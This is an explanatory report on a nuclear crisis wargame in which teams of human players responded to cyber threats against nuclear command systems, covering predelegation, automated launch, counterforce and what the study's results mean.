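# Handing nuclear launch decisions to automated systems in crisis wargames

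## Nuclear command systems, cyber attack and crisis wargames

In a nuclear crisis wargame, people play the leaders of a country close to nuclear war and decide what its forces should do. One large example is the International Crisis Wargame, which 580 people played in 115 teams. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) reported the players' choices in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*.

Each team acted as the cabinet of a fictional country, Our State, whose equally strong neighbour had seized one of its regions. The players decided among themselves who would fill roles such as head of state, minister of defence and intelligence adviser. Some teams then received a handout describing intelligence reports that the neighbour had found a way to attack the computer systems behind Our State's nuclear forces. The handout described the attack as likely to succeed and as one that "cuts off Our State's ability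 to launch nuclear attacks" for an unknown length of time. It was "unclear" how to repair the weakness. The cabinet had to write down what it would do, given that it still had its missiles, bombers and submarines but could no longer count on reaching them.

Some teams chose predelegation, which means authorising lower-ranking people in advance to launch under stated conditions. Others chose automated launch, in which a machine launches the weapons once set conditions are met, without a further human decision. Both allow a launch when communication with the capital is cut, but they also take the launch decision away from the cabinet, which has more reason to keep it than any other decision.

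### From warning sensor to launch order

A country's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) system consists of the people, sensors and networks that detect an attack and carry launch orders. The United States publishes an outline of its system, which works roughly as follows.

Infrared satellites detect a missile's heat within minutes of lift-off, and ground radars then track it, according to Cortino and Murphy (2026) in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*. Staff compare what the sensors report. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3* explains that a warning is more credible when it rests on two sources that work on different physical principles, since a fault that affects a radar is unlikely to affect an infrared satellite at the same moment. A senior commander then judges whether an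 attack on North America is under way. The president, the secretary of defence and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff receive that judgement in an emergency conference call.

Only the president can order a launch. The order goes to the crews of land-based missiles, submarines and bombers as an "emergency action message", which carries proof that it is genuine. Harvey (2024) adds in *U.S. Nuclear Command and Control for the 21st Century* that the command system must keep control of whatever forces survive the first exchange. An intercontinental missile can arrive from Russia in less than thirty minutes, so if the president wants to decide before the warheads land, everything before the order has to fit inside that time.

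### Always and never

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems must ensure that nuclear weapons always work when the legitimate authority orders their use and never work otherwise, whether through accident, theft or a rogue officer. The political scientist Peter Feaver named this the always/never problem, according to the Nautilus Institute's *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?*.

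If a country locks its missiles with codes that only the head of state holds, a rogue colonel at a missile base cannot launch them, but neither can a loyal colonel after an enemy warhead has killed the head of state. Giving the colonel the codes lets the arsenal fire after the capital has been destroyed, but the country's safety then depends on his temper and on how well he reads an ambiguous radar screen. The change makes it more likely that the weapons can always be fired when needed, but less certain that they will never be fired by mistake or without authorization.

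Lindsay (2019), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, describes a general trade-off. Weapons that are ready to fire at a moment's notice, or that fire automatically, are more likely to go off when nobody wanted them to, while weapons behind many safeguards are more likely to be lost or disabled before anyone can use them. Some improvements reduce both risks. Better authentication of orders, for example, makes crews quicker to obey a real order and harder to fool with a fake one. Lindsay grants that digital technology offers many such improvements, but he thinks they also bring more complicated ways of failing and more places for an intruder to get in.

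### Second strike, counterforce and crisis stability

Nuclear deterrence rests largely on the second strike, which is retaliation after absorbing a nuclear attack. If an enemy knows that retaliation will come, striking first gains it little. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, argues that weaknesses in command and control make a secure second strike harder to obtain than much writing on nuclear strategy assumes. A submarine at sea may survive an attack that destroys every base at home, but it cannot retaliate if the launch order never reaches it.

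Many American war games and studies during the Cold War opened with a Soviet salvo against Washington and high-altitude nuclear bursts over Nebraska to knock out electrical power, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Communication Disruption Attacks on NC3*. The attacker in these scenarios only needed to make the American response uncoordinated, and so less destructive than the undamaged force could have managed.

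An attack on an adversary's nuclear forces or on their command system goes by the name of counterforce. The weapon need not be nuclear: an air strike on a missile silo counts, and so does a computer attack on NC3. (The U.S. Department of Defense uses the word more widely, for strikes on an enemy's military capabilities in general.)

Counterforce is dangerous partly because a government that expects to lose its ability to retaliate has a reason to fire while it still can. Schneider and colleagues, following the nuclear-policy scholar James Acton, define crisis stability as "the absence of incentives to use nuclear weapons first".

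This definition of crisis stability covers incentives to strike first, so it leaves out accidental launches by a machine. A country that installed automatic retaliation could feel less pressure to strike first, because its retaliation was assured, and so score well on crisis stability while becoming more likely to start a war through a software fault. Schneider and colleagues recognize this danger. In measuring stability, they recorded first use and also whether teams raised the readiness of their nuclear forces, predelegated authority, automated launch or mounted counterforce campaigns.

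### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental use

The difference between wanting to strike and striking by mistake is important enough to need fixed terms.

In deliberate use, a government chooses to launch nuclear weapons. For example, it may believe that an enemy attack is hours away and decide, after deliberation, to strike the enemy's missile silos first.

In inadvertent use, leaders also give the order, but only because events have led to a situation that neither side intended. Lindsay describes an attack on networks that serve both conventional and nuclear forces. The attacker is trying to win a conventional war, but the other side thinks a nuclear attack has begun and responds before its own weapons become useless.

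In accidental use, no leader decides to launch. A fault in the command system or in an intruder's malicious code triggers the launch, and crews may carry out the order believing it is genuine.

Not all writers keep these terms apart, and Lindsay describes accidental launches as "inadvertent" breakdowns of the "never" rule. He lists launches by officers who lack the authority separately, and these fit none of the three categories very well. The distinction is still useful because a remedy for one danger can worsen another. A government may predelegate or automate launch decisions so that it feels no need to strike first. According to Schneider and colleagues, this can reduce the pressure towards deliberate use but weaken the safety and control that guard against the other two dangers.

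### What a cyber attack could do

Americans have worried about break-ins to military computers for more than forty years. Schneider and colleagues trace this worry to *WarGames*, a 1983 film in which a teenager hacks into a nuclear command system. President Reagan ordered a review of the real system's weaknesses, and a 1984 directive warned that foreign countries were already making wide use of technology for exploiting electronic systems.

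An intruder's simplest option is to block communications. Cutting the feed from sensors hides an incoming attack, and disabling the channel for launch orders leaves the weapons intact but prevents commanders from launching them. The handout in the International Crisis Wargame described only the blocking of launch orders.

Delay can do nearly as much harm when a missile's flight lasts half an hour. If reports arrive garbled and officers have to confirm them by voice, the president has less time to think. Cimbala (2022) argues in *Nuclear-Crisis Management and Cyber War* that shorter decision times raise the risk of both missing a real attack and detecting one that is not real.

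Attackers can use deception to cause the second error, or to undermine leaders' confidence in anything they see. *NC3 Systems and Strategic Stability* (Hayes, Kampmark and colleagues, 2019) reports on a workshop where fifty specialists discussed counterfeit data showing strikes that had not happened, and the spoofing of systems that help commanders interpret warnings. Cimbala points out that malicious code can also confuse the signals two governments are trying to send each other during a crisis, simply by destroying or altering information.

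Doing any of this to a working nuclear force would be very hard. Lindsay compares it to Stuxnet, the sabotage of Iranian uranium enrichment that he attributes to the United States and Israel. Stuxnet took years of preparation and a great deal of intelligence, though its target was only a plant that made fuel. An attacker targeting NC3 would have to learn the particular equipment, rehearse the operation, and predict how its operators would work around the damage. The attacker would also want some insurance in case the attack failed, so Lindsay expects attempts mainly from states with their own nuclear weapons.

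A total cut-off is harder still, because large nuclear powers have many ways to send the same message. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate of 250 systems in American NC3, on the ground, in the air and in space. Orders can travel by telephone line, undersea cable, relay aircraft or satellite. If an attack destroys the fixed command centres, airborne ones can take over, and one of these aircraft, the E-6B, can itself launch land-based missiles. In the 1960s the United States also had a missile designed to broadcast launch codes in flight.

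Duplicate channels for launch orders lower the chance that an attacker can cut them all. Suppose that a country has five channels and that an attacker has an 80 per cent chance of cutting each one. If the channels fail independently, the chance of cutting all five is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 per cent. If the chance of cutting each channel is 50 per cent, the chance of cutting all five is about 3 per cent.

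The five channels may not fail independently, because if they all run the same software, one flaw could disable every one of them. Hays and Mineiro (2024), in *Modernizing space-based nuclear command, control, and communications*, quote General Chance Saltzman of the US Space Force, who asks how many satellites an enemy would have to shoot down if command and control ran across 400 of them. That is a good argument when the threat is missiles, but 400 satellites of identical design may offer much less protection against malicious code. Lindsay therefore recommends mixing different kinds of equipment as well as duplicating it, though he concedes that mixed systems are harder to engineer.

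Cortino and Murphy report that experts frequently question whether the American communications built to survive an attack would do so, and US law requires the Pentagon to assess every year how well NC3 would withstand a cyber attack. Other countries' systems may be more vulnerable. Hayes and colleagues found that the nine nuclear-armed states have technically dissimilar systems and share no standard of performance. If a small force has few communication channels, an attacker has fewer to cut.

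Schneider and colleagues accept that the attack in their handout is unlikely unless a state has built a highly centralised NC3 system with very few backups. They chose this worst case to test whether even an extreme cyber threat would change what people did. The cabinets in the game therefore faced a much clearer and more complete threat than a real cabinet probably would.

### Why researchers use wargames

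A wargame's purpose determines what people can learn from its result. A teaching game, such as one at a staff college, is meant to give players practice in deciding under pressure. The instructor may steer events towards the day's lesson, so the players' choices are poor evidence of anything beyond the classroom.

Sponsors run exploratory games to find problems they have not thought of. Players can invent their own options, and umpires often decide on the spot what happens next. A single run can reveal a danger that planners had missed, but it cannot show how common the players' reaction would be or what caused it, because events would unfold differently with the next group.

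An experimental wargame allows much less of this freedom so that its runs can be compared. The organisers repeat it many times and vary only one or a few features between runs. In the International Crisis Wargame, every team had the same background material and filled in the same form, but the designers randomly selected which teams would learn of a weakness in their NC3. If those teams then ordered automated launches more often than the rest, learning of the weakness would be a plausible cause. To keep the runs comparable, the designers left out a live opponent, and no umpire told teams how their orders had turned out.

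The historical record, the usual alternative to a wargame, offers almost no evidence about cyber attacks on nuclear command systems. Schneider and colleagues point out that no database of such attacks exists and that the technical facts about what one could achieve are probably secret. The few cases that became public might differ systematically from those that did not. A survey can present an invented crisis to thousands of people, but each of them answers alone. In this game, a group of four to six people argued for about three hours over two stages of a crisis and wrote down its reasons, which is at least closer to how a cabinet works. Thomas Schelling, the economist and strategist who took part in Cold War games, recalled that participants came to see a game as "either real or as one that could be real".

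There is debate over whether such immersion makes players behave as leaders would. Despite the long history of wargaming, Schneider and colleagues found very little empirical work on what makes one game better than another. They had to borrow from experimental design in the social sciences to decide basic matters such as how many moves to allow, how many sides to include and how abstract to make the story.

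## How the International Crisis Wargame was run

A session of the International Crisis Wargame took about three hours, and most teams worked through two crises in that time. Facilitators sat with the teams and read nearly all their instructions from a script. The timings in their guide, the Hoover Institution's *Facilitator Game Overview*, add up to 150 to 165 minutes without breaks, including roughly 100 for the first crisis.

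### The crisis over the Gray Region

The session opened with a 20-to-30-minute briefing on two neighbouring countries, Our State and Other State. Each has a $15 trillion economy and armed forces of about the same size and quality. They trade heavily with each other despite a long dispute over the Gray Region, a stretch of coast with a major port. The region belongs to Our State and has some autonomy, but nearly half of its people are ethnically Other State.

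Players could look up the details in booklets such as the Hoover Institution's *The Executive*, given to whoever played the head of state. On the first evening, a protest turns into a riot, and two security officers and three protesters die. Television and radio in the region go off the air within three hours, and the internet and telephones go down at midnight. Other State mobilises troops along the border and sends ships to sea. At five the next morning, nine hours after the riot, its government announces that it now rules the Gray Region and will defend it by any means, "including the nuclear option".

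The cabinet learns from its intelligence service that Other State planned all of this. The service also believes that Other State would use nuclear weapons if its conventional forces were at risk of defeat, so a successful counter-attack could provoke a nuclear strike.

Both countries have nuclear-armed bombers, submarines and land-based missiles, and according to the booklet both could retaliate after a nuclear attack. Our State's NC3 is digital and depends on land lines and satellites, and the authority to fire is centralised. Nuclear forces are only partly ready at the start, and a launch would take six to twelve hours. The cabinet in the first scenario therefore had hours to think, compared with the minutes an American president might have when facing Russian missiles.

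### Two handouts and four groups

Each team received two handouts before choosing roles or opening the booklets. One showed whether the team had a cyber exploit, meaning a way to break into Other State's NC3 and cut off its ability to launch. The other showed whether the team had a cyber vulnerability, meaning that Other State could do the same to them. Teams with neither still got both handouts. The organisers assigned the combinations of exploit and vulnerability at random.

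| Group | Exploit against Other State's NC3 | Vulnerability in own NC3 | Teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full treatment | Yes | Yes | 30 |
| Exploit only | Yes | No | 27 |
| Vulnerability only | No | Yes | 29 or 30 |
| Control | No | No | 28 or 29 |

The team numbers come from *Appendix A*, the study's supplementary data. Two of them are uncertain because the totals row shows 29 teams each for the vulnerability-only and control groups, but the site figures add up to 30 and 28, respectively.

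Teams with the exploit read that it was new, had "a high probability of success", and would stop Other State from launching for an undetermined time. The attack would be fairly covert, though Other State might eventually trace it, and it was unclear how long access would last.

The vulnerability sheet had almost the same wording with the countries reversed, because Schneider and colleagues wanted the two treatments to be as symmetrical as possible. It ended differently, with the statement that it was "unclear how to mitigate the NC3 vulnerability". Teams with the vulnerability could decide to look for a fix, but nothing in their materials suggested that one existed.

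The sheets also differed slightly in who had made the estimate. Teams with the exploit saw the high probability of success stated as fact, while teams with the vulnerability saw it as Other State's own assessment, reported by Our State's intelligence service. This gave a sceptical player a little more room to doubt it. Teams with the vulnerability also had to reconcile two conflicting documents, because they could retaliate after a nuclear attack according to the booklet, but the enemy could probably prevent it according to the handout.

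### From discussion to response plan

The players next had five minutes to divide up the cabinet posts. The posts were head of state, minister of defence, minister of state, economic adviser and intelligence adviser, plus national security adviser if there was a sixth player. If the players could not agree, the facilitator assigned the posts at random. Each booklet was labelled with one post but contained everyone's reports, so no player had information that the others lacked.

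The cabinet then had fifty minutes to read, argue and fill in a single response plan. Facilitators announced when thirty, ten and five minutes remained. They could explain how to complete the form but not comment on the cabinet's decisions. If players asked about something outside the materials, such as the character of Other State's leaders, facilitators told them to use their best judgement. If the cabinet could not reach a consensus, it could vote, and players who lost the vote could record their objections later in the survey.

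The response plan had four parts:

- a description of the course of action, in the team's own words;
- a list of sixteen possible actions, on which the team marked the ones it wanted;
- a description of the situation that the team hoped to bring about;
- a list of objectives, on which the team ranked the ones that mattered to its plan and then crossed out any that had played no part.

Automated launch and predelegation were probably not among the sixteen actions, so a team that wanted a machine to launch its weapons probably had to think of the idea and write it in. Schneider and colleagues report what share of teams chose nuclear alert, air attacks, special forces operations and several other measures, but give no such figure for automation or predelegation. They call the evidence for both "latent" in the response plans, and the orders they quote are in the teams' own words.

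The Hoover Institution's *Strategic Plan* (2023) is a form on which a cabinet and a military commander make separate plans. It has a box for automating nuclear weapons to launch on warning of an enemy launch. Players can also tick predelegation, then mark whether it applies if there is credible warning of a launch or if they doubt their ability to command the weapons.

If a team's plan in the International Crisis Wargame didn't mention automation, the team may have rejected the idea or never considered it. A checkbox for automation lets researchers count how many teams chose it and how many turned it down, but it may also suggest the idea to people who wouldn't have thought of it themselves.

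After a team handed in its plan, each player had fifteen minutes to complete an individual survey. The organisers wrote a separate version for each of the four groups. Players with a vulnerability answered a question about its role in their plan, and players with an exploit explained why they had or had not used it.

The organisers depended on these answers because they kept notes on the discussions in only some of the games. In an interview with The Record, *Wargames director Jackie Schneider on why cyber is one of 'the most interesting scholarly puzzles'*, Schneider explained that a response plan represents a kind of group consensus. Surveys let her ask individuals why they made a choice and whether someone at the table had been very dominant.

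### The second scenario

After a break, the players returned for a shorter briefing on a much worse crisis. In this scenario, Other State had invaded Our State, mobilised its nuclear forces and was considering the "preemptive use of nuclear weapons". The information on the two handouts still applied. Cabinets had thirty minutes to write a new response plan, and each player then filled in a second survey.

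The second scenario continued the story of the first, but the team's earlier actions did not carry over, and facilitators told players to treat it as a standalone event. A cabinet that had given launch authority to its submarine captains in the first scenario had to write the order again in the second if it still wanted it. The game also ended before a false alarm could trigger an automated launch system, so no team faced the consequences of having one.

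Only 97 of the 115 teams played the second scenario. The other 18 were the three teams in Bangkok, the three at the Naval Postgraduate School, and twelve of the fourteen in one of the two runs at the Naval War College. Going by the appendix's site figures, between 22 and 28 teams in each of the four groups played this scenario, the one in which nuclear war was closest.

### Three hypotheses

Schneider and colleagues designed the four groups to test three competing ideas about how a new military technology might lead to nuclear war.

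The first idea is that uncertainty causes fear, which causes escalation. A government that doubts whether it could retaliate may strike first, or loosen control over its weapons so that they can still be fired if the capital is cut off. Ashton Carter, who later became US secretary of defence, warned in the 1980s that the superpowers could fear the vulnerability of their command systems so much that they would "take seriously the need to strike first". If this is right, the vulnerability-only teams should be the most likely to use nuclear weapons, put them on alert, or predelegate or automate launch decisions, followed by the full-treatment teams. Exploit-only and control teams have no weakness to fear, so they should be the least likely to do these things.

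This first hypothesis treats nuclear first use and automation as results of the same fear, although automation can also relieve the pressure to strike first. If vulnerable teams turned to automation but never fired first, only half of the prediction would hold.

The second hypothesis was that uncertainty makes people cautious. Several earlier studies had found little or no sign that cyber operations make crises more violent. Schneider told The Record her hunch is that people first have to work out what a cyber attack did and whether that was intended, which gives them some emotional distance. If so, teams with a vulnerability would be less likely to use nuclear weapons than exploit-only or control teams. Full-treatment teams would also hold back their own exploit for fear of retaliation by Other State.

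The third hypothesis concerns misplaced certainty, which is having more confidence in a capability or remedy than the available information supports. The political scientists Jennifer Mitzen and Randall Schweller argue that people in dangerous situations often crave certainty, and that the resulting overconfidence can lead to war. A cyber exploit adds time pressure because the vulnerability it relies on may be closed at any moment. Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay point out that a state with such a short-lived advantage has a reason to back it with other military threats while it lasts.

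If the third hypothesis is right, the two groups with an exploit should be the most likely to use it, launch counterforce campaigns and use nuclear weapons. They might also put forces on alert or predelegate, but to support their own attack rather than out of fear for their communications. An order to predelegate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which handouts the team had and what reason it gave.

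The first hypothesis predicts more nuclear use by vulnerability-only teams and the third predicts more by exploit-only teams, so comparing these two groups is the best way to distinguish the hypotheses. Full-treatment teams are less useful here because both hypotheses predict that they will be aggressive. The second and third hypotheses could both be true, since vulnerability could make teams cautious while an exploit makes them bold.

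### Who played

The organisers ran the game twelve times at eleven locations, counting the virtual version as a location. Schneider's *International Crisis Stability War Game* dates the series to 2017–2020, but the Hoover Institution says it started in 2018. The first fully virtual session took place over Zoom in May 2020, according to the Hoover Institution's *International Crisis War Game* (2020).

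The average team had five members. About 71 per cent of the players were American, and the rest came from more than thirty other countries. Roughly 73 per cent were men. The players were much more experienced than the students who take part in most laboratory studies. Of the players, 56 per cent called themselves senior professionals with at least fifteen years of work experience, 26 per cent were in mid-career, and 18 per cent were students or at entry level.

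Although only 16 per cent of players claimed nuclear expertise and 15 per cent cyber expertise, 60 of the 115 teams had at least one nuclear expert and 60 had at least one cyber expert.

The players varied a lot by site. In Thailand they were Indian and Pakistani experts who had come for unofficial talks between their countries. Most of those in Norway and Argentina were naval officers. The session at Sandia National Laboratories drew technical nuclear specialists and people starting careers in nuclear policy, while graduate students played at MIT and Tufts. The Stanford session brought together Silicon Valley technologists, diplomats and policy experts. The people who played virtually ranged from students to a former head of state.

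The four groups were spread unevenly across these sites. For example, six of the fourteen teams in one Naval War College run had only the vulnerability, but none of the five teams in Norway did.

The organisers generally advertised a game about an "international crisis" without mentioning cyber operations, so that players would not arrive expecting to use them. Some advertisements did mention new technologies, including cyber. The organisers did not pay players, though many played at events that their employer or the host was already paying them to attend.

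### Why the designers kept the game simple

Schneider and colleagues, who also wrote a 2021 article on the game as a research method, invented the countries for two reasons. Many players were current or former officials, and the designers wanted them to speak freely without worrying about revealing their government's secrets. The designers also wanted to learn how people behave in nuclear crises generally, and a game about Taiwan or Kashmir might mainly have measured what players already thought about those places.

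The disguise only partly worked. When asked in the survey whether they had thought of a particular country while playing, 59 per cent of players said yes. Their answers included India and Pakistan, Russia and Crimea, North Korea, Germany and Venezuela. The designers found no pattern linking particular sessions to particular real crises, so these associations may add noise to the results without biasing them in one direction.

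The designers made Our State and Other State equally strong so that teams would differ only in what their handouts said, and the balance of power could not explain why some behaved differently. They wondered whether a stronger or weaker enemy would change the results, but they did not have enough teams to test this, so they asked about it in the survey instead. Adding one more version of the enemy would have doubled the number of groups from four to eight, leaving about fourteen teams in each.

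Each scenario was one move by one side, which made the game easy to repeat over several years. With a live opponent, two teams that began with identical information could soon have faced quite different crises, depending on how aggressive their opponents were.

The designers worried that players with only one move might do something dramatic that they would never do in a longer crisis. Two signs that players were thinking beyond that move partly reassured them. Many response plans contained conditional statements of the form "if Other State does this, then we would do that", and many players who had not used their exploit in the first scenario explained that they were saving it for later. But an order for automatic retaliation is also a conditional statement, so the format may have made such orders more likely by letting players deal with the future only through conditional statements.

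A session of several hours was more expensive than a questionnaire, but the players seem to have been more attentive. The designers gave the same scenario to one group as a virtual wargame and to another as a survey, then tested whether they had understood it. In the wargame 97.5 per cent answered correctly, against 73 per cent in the survey.

The designers chose a worst-case cyber threat because earlier research had found that cyber operations rarely change how people behave. If the handouts had described a weak attack and the teams had ignored it, the designers could not have told whether cyber attacks on NC3 do not matter or whether this one was too weak. If teams ignored an attack that would probably cut off their whole arsenal, the designers could conclude that lesser attacks would not matter much either. This reasoning is sound if the threat has no effect, but it helps much less if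 the threat changes what teams order, because a cabinet that would automate its weapons in the worst case might not do so when it stood to lose one communication channel out of several.

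## What the teams did with nuclear forces and cyber weapons

No team fired a nuclear weapon in the first scenario, whichever handouts it had received. Most teams relied on diplomacy and sanctions, and mobilised troops without counter-attacking. Almost a quarter of the plans used the phrase "status quo", and only three suggested using the crisis to gain something for Our State. Even so, 38 of the 115 teams (33 per cent) ordered a nuclear alert, which raises the readiness of nuclear forces without using them.

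Teams responded much more violently in the second scenario, in which Other State's army had crossed the border and its leaders were considering a nuclear strike. Schneider and colleagues report that 85 per cent of teams ordered air attacks and 78 per cent attacked at sea, but only 37 per cent chose a counter-invasion. The number of teams that put nuclear forces on alert rose to 79 of 97 (81 per cent), and nine teams used nuclear weapons.

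The table shows how the four groups differed. "Joint" marks a figure that covers two groups together.

| Group | Alert, first scenario | Attack on enemy NC3, first scenario | Alert, second scenario | Attack on enemy NC3, second scenario | Nuclear use, second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full treatment | 38% | about 22% | almost 90% (joint) | 92% | 11% |
| Exploit only | 41% | 45% | almost 90% (joint) | 82% | 21% |
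| Vulnerability only | 28% | few or none | about 73% (joint) | just over 30% (joint) | 0% |
| Control | 28% | few or none | about 73% (joint) | just over 30% (joint) | 0% |
| All teams | 33% | 17% | 81% | 62% | 9% |

Some of these entries are calculated from other figures. Schneider and colleagues write that full-treatment teams used their exploit about half as often as exploit-only teams in the first scenario, which gives a rate of roughly 22 per cent. Those two groups account for 18 or 19 of the 19 attacks on enemy NC3 that *Appendix A* records for that scenario, so the other teams made at most one. The 73 per cent is a joint figure for the teams without exploits, calculated by subtracting the alerts of teams with exploits from the total of 79. Vulnerability-only teams were the least likely of any group to go on alert.

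In the first scenario, the gap in alerts between teams with and without an exploit was 11 percentage points, or about six teams. The gap in nuclear use is more striking but is based on even fewer teams. In the second scenario, 21 per cent of the 24 exploit-only teams and 11 per cent of the 26 full-treatment teams used nuclear weapons, which comes to five and three teams. That makes eight, but the appendix lists nine. The article doesn't explain the difference, and its statement that no team without an exploit used nuclear weapons is true only if the ninth team had one.

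The appendix has another error. It says 67 teams attacked enemy NC3 in the second scenario, but its breakdowns by site, gender and age each add up to 60. The percentages for the four groups also imply a total of about 60, so the correct figure is probably 62 per cent rather than the printed 69 per cent.

Of the nine teams that used nuclear weapons, three played at Stanford and one at each of six other sites. None of the 14 teams at MIT used them. Having a nuclear expert doesn't seem to have made teams less likely to use them, since six of the nine had one, compared with about half of all teams in that scenario.

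Elsewhere, the group sometimes stopped a player who wanted to use nuclear weapons. One reported being "overruled and impeached as head of executive." Schneider and colleagues interpret the low numbers as a sign that the nuclear taboo, the strong norm against using these weapons, held for most teams even when nuclear war was close.

### Attacks on the enemy's command system

Players were far more willing to attack Other State's NC3 than to fire a nuclear weapon. When surveyed about their reasons, players in both scenarios most often said they wanted to limit Other State's ability to launch a nuclear attack. Many also selected "less escalatory option", and many teams argued that Other State might never find out who had attacked.

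The belief that this was a mild measure is hard to reconcile with the attack's effect, which would be to leave a nuclear-armed government unable to command its deterrent in the middle of a war. Unlike an air strike on a missile base, a cyber attack may kill no one and be invisible from space. But in both cases the targeted government loses the use of its missiles, and it may well assume that a nuclear strike is about to follow.

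Some teams worried about this, and many of those that did not use their exploit feared nuclear retaliation. One full-treatment team left Other State's command system working "to avoid unintended effects".

Full-treatment teams had a further reason to hold back, because Other State could do the same to them. This seems to have had some effect in the first scenario, where they used the exploit about half as often as exploit-only teams, and 23 per cent of their players said that the vulnerability had restrained their use of cyber attacks. In the second scenario that restraint disappeared, and their rate of use rose to 92 per cent, slightly above that of exploit-only teams. The shared weakness had become a reason to use the cyber weapon first. One team wrote that it had to assume its own NC3 was compromised and would therefore attack Other State's "to buy time in preventing nuclear attack".

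A newer game, Tantalus, gives more reason for hope about deterrence. Booth and Reddie (2026) describe it in *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?*, which covers 394 games with 1,090 players. Each player picks an action, hears any threats from the other players, and may then change the action before it takes effect, so the researchers can see attacks that a player planned and then dropped. Threats stopped planned cyber attacks about as often as they stopped conventional ones.

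The results of the two games conflict less than they first appear to. In Tantalus, an opponent makes an explicit threat to deter the planned action. In the other game, Other State never warned Our State against interfering with its NC3, and the full-treatment teams knew only that it had a similar weapon. Booth and Reddie also found that players threatened retaliation for cyber attacks much less often than for physical ones, as if they thought cyber attacks were inevitable. Mutual vulnerability may therefore deter poorly when nobody mentions it, and a clear warning might have held back more of the full-treatment teams.

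The most surprising figure in the table is the "just over 30 per cent" for teams that had no exploit. About 15 of these 47 teams ordered an attack on Other State's NC3 after reading in their handouts that they had "no access" to it. One control team planned to "deter nuclear attack by cyber attack on nuclear C3". Schneider and colleagues conclude that these players came to the game already confident in cyber weapons, and that many of them made the attack central to their plan.

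The form probably encouraged teams to choose a cyber attack on nuclear command and control, even if they lacked the exploit. The attack was one of sixteen actions on the list that Schneider and colleagues reproduce, and every team received the same list. A team without the exploit could tick that box as easily as the one for diplomacy, and may have forgotten the handout by the second scenario. The list has no box for automating or predelegating launches. Plans that describe the attack in a team's own words are better evidence of overconfidence than ticked boxes, but Schneider and colleagues don't report how many of the 15 or so did that.

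### Plans to disarm Other State

Counterforce needed a different kind of count, because a ticked box for "air attack" doesn't show whether the target was a tank column or a missile silo. Schneider and colleagues therefore read each team's written description of its plan for the second scenario and picked out those that explicitly discussed counterforce. There were 43 such plans among the 97 teams. They fell into three kinds:

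- 20 plans relied on the cyber attack against Other State's NC3;
- 19 combined that cyber attack with attacks by other means, such as air strikes on nuclear weapons;
- 4 used other means without the cyber attack.

Thirty-nine of the 43 plans included the cyber attack. The four teams that left it out had no exploit in their handouts, so every team that had an exploit and wrote about disarming Other State intended to use it.

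A typical plan from an exploit-only team was to cut Other State's communications, destroy its nuclear weapons with conventional strikes while nobody could order their launch, then retake the lost territory and compel a surrender. Another exploit-only team planned to carry out the cyber attack, tell Other State about it, and give it three hours to withdraw before moving to a nuclear attack.

The order of the steps matters because the exploit's effect is temporary, and a cabinet that used it and then waited would have provoked the enemy for nothing. Gartzke and Lindsay (2016), in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, argue that cyber operations usually complement other kinds of power and do little alone. That is often reassuring, since a state cannot win a war by hacking, but it is dangerous in a nuclear crisis because the hack is most useful to a government that bombs immediately afterward. Schneider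 and colleagues see this "cyber commitment problem" in the 19 combined plans.

The coding shows that cyber attacks and other counterforce attacks went together, but not which led to which. A team might have chosen air strikes because the exploit made them look safe, or it might have decided to disarm Other State and then chosen every means on the list. Schneider and colleagues favour the first explanation. They report that exploit-only teams were more likely to choose air or naval counterforce strikes, but they do not break the 43 plans down by group.

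The vulnerability-only teams ordered the fewest nuclear alerts, which suggests that fear for their own weapons did not drive the alerts. Exploit-only teams seem to have ordered alerts to prepare for the enemy's response to their own attack. One of these teams planned to alert its forces "to reduce vulnerability to preemption" while it triggered the exploit.

### Why a known weakness did not lead to a first strike

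The fear hypothesis is that a government unsure of its ability to retaliate may strike first. For this to happen, the cabinet must believe that an attack is coming, that it can still launch its weapons now but may not be able to later, and that it would be better off firing first than waiting. The second scenario included the threat of attack, and the vulnerability handout gave the cabinet a reason to hurry.

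None of the 23 vulnerability-only teams in that scenario used nuclear weapons, compared with about five of the 24 exploit-only teams. No team in any group wrote in its plan that fear about its own NC3 was the reason for using nuclear weapons. In the survey, a majority of players said the vulnerability had encouraged nuclear use in only one team. That team also had an exploit, and most of its players said the exploit had influenced them too.

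Players in vulnerability-only teams more often said that the vulnerability had made them more restrained about nuclear weapons. Sixty per cent said so in the first scenario and 48 per cent in the second. One of these teams wrote that it should avoid nuclear war because Other State could reach its command system, but it could not reach Other State's.

This counts heavily against the idea that fear leads straight to a first strike, at least between equals. There are two complications, though.

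Restraint was sometimes closer to resignation. One player explained the decision not to use nuclear weapons with "we didn't think we'd be able to with their cyber exploit", and others thought their NC3 might already be compromised. The handout described an attack that Other State *could* make. Players who believed it had already happened were under no pressure to fire while there was still time, so their restraint is a weak test of the fear hypothesis.

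Neither the vulnerable teams nor the control teams used nuclear weapons. The caution hypothesis, that uncertainty makes governments hold back, predicted less nuclear use by vulnerable teams than by control teams, but the vulnerable teams could not go lower than the control teams' zero. The two groups also went on alert equally often in the first scenario. The evidence that a weakness actively restrained teams therefore comes from the survey answers and the lower rate of alerts in the second scenario. This is reasonably good support for the caution hypothesis, but it is weaker than the evidence against the idea that vulnerable teams would strike first out of fear.

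However, the fear hypothesis also predicted that vulnerable governments would loosen control of their weapons, and some vulnerable teams did so by automating or predelegating launches.

Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, also allows that fear could lead a country to strike first when the two sides are unequal. She thinks a small nuclear state such as North Korea would need only "a small nudge" about its command system to fire first. She cites a 2022 North Korean law that threatens nuclear use if a fatal attack on important targets appears to be coming. Our State was as strong as its enemy and had submarines at sea, so waiting was less risky for its cabinets.

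### Misplaced certainty

The exploit, rather than the vulnerability, was associated with nuclear alert, counterforce and nuclear use, as the hypothesis about misplaced certainty predicted. Schneider and colleagues' best evidence of overconfidence is that players tended to assume the exploit would work but that they could fix the vulnerability, even though the two handouts matched closely. Many teams with the vulnerability planned to patch their systems or demonstrate their resilience, although they had read that it was unclear how to mitigate the weakness.

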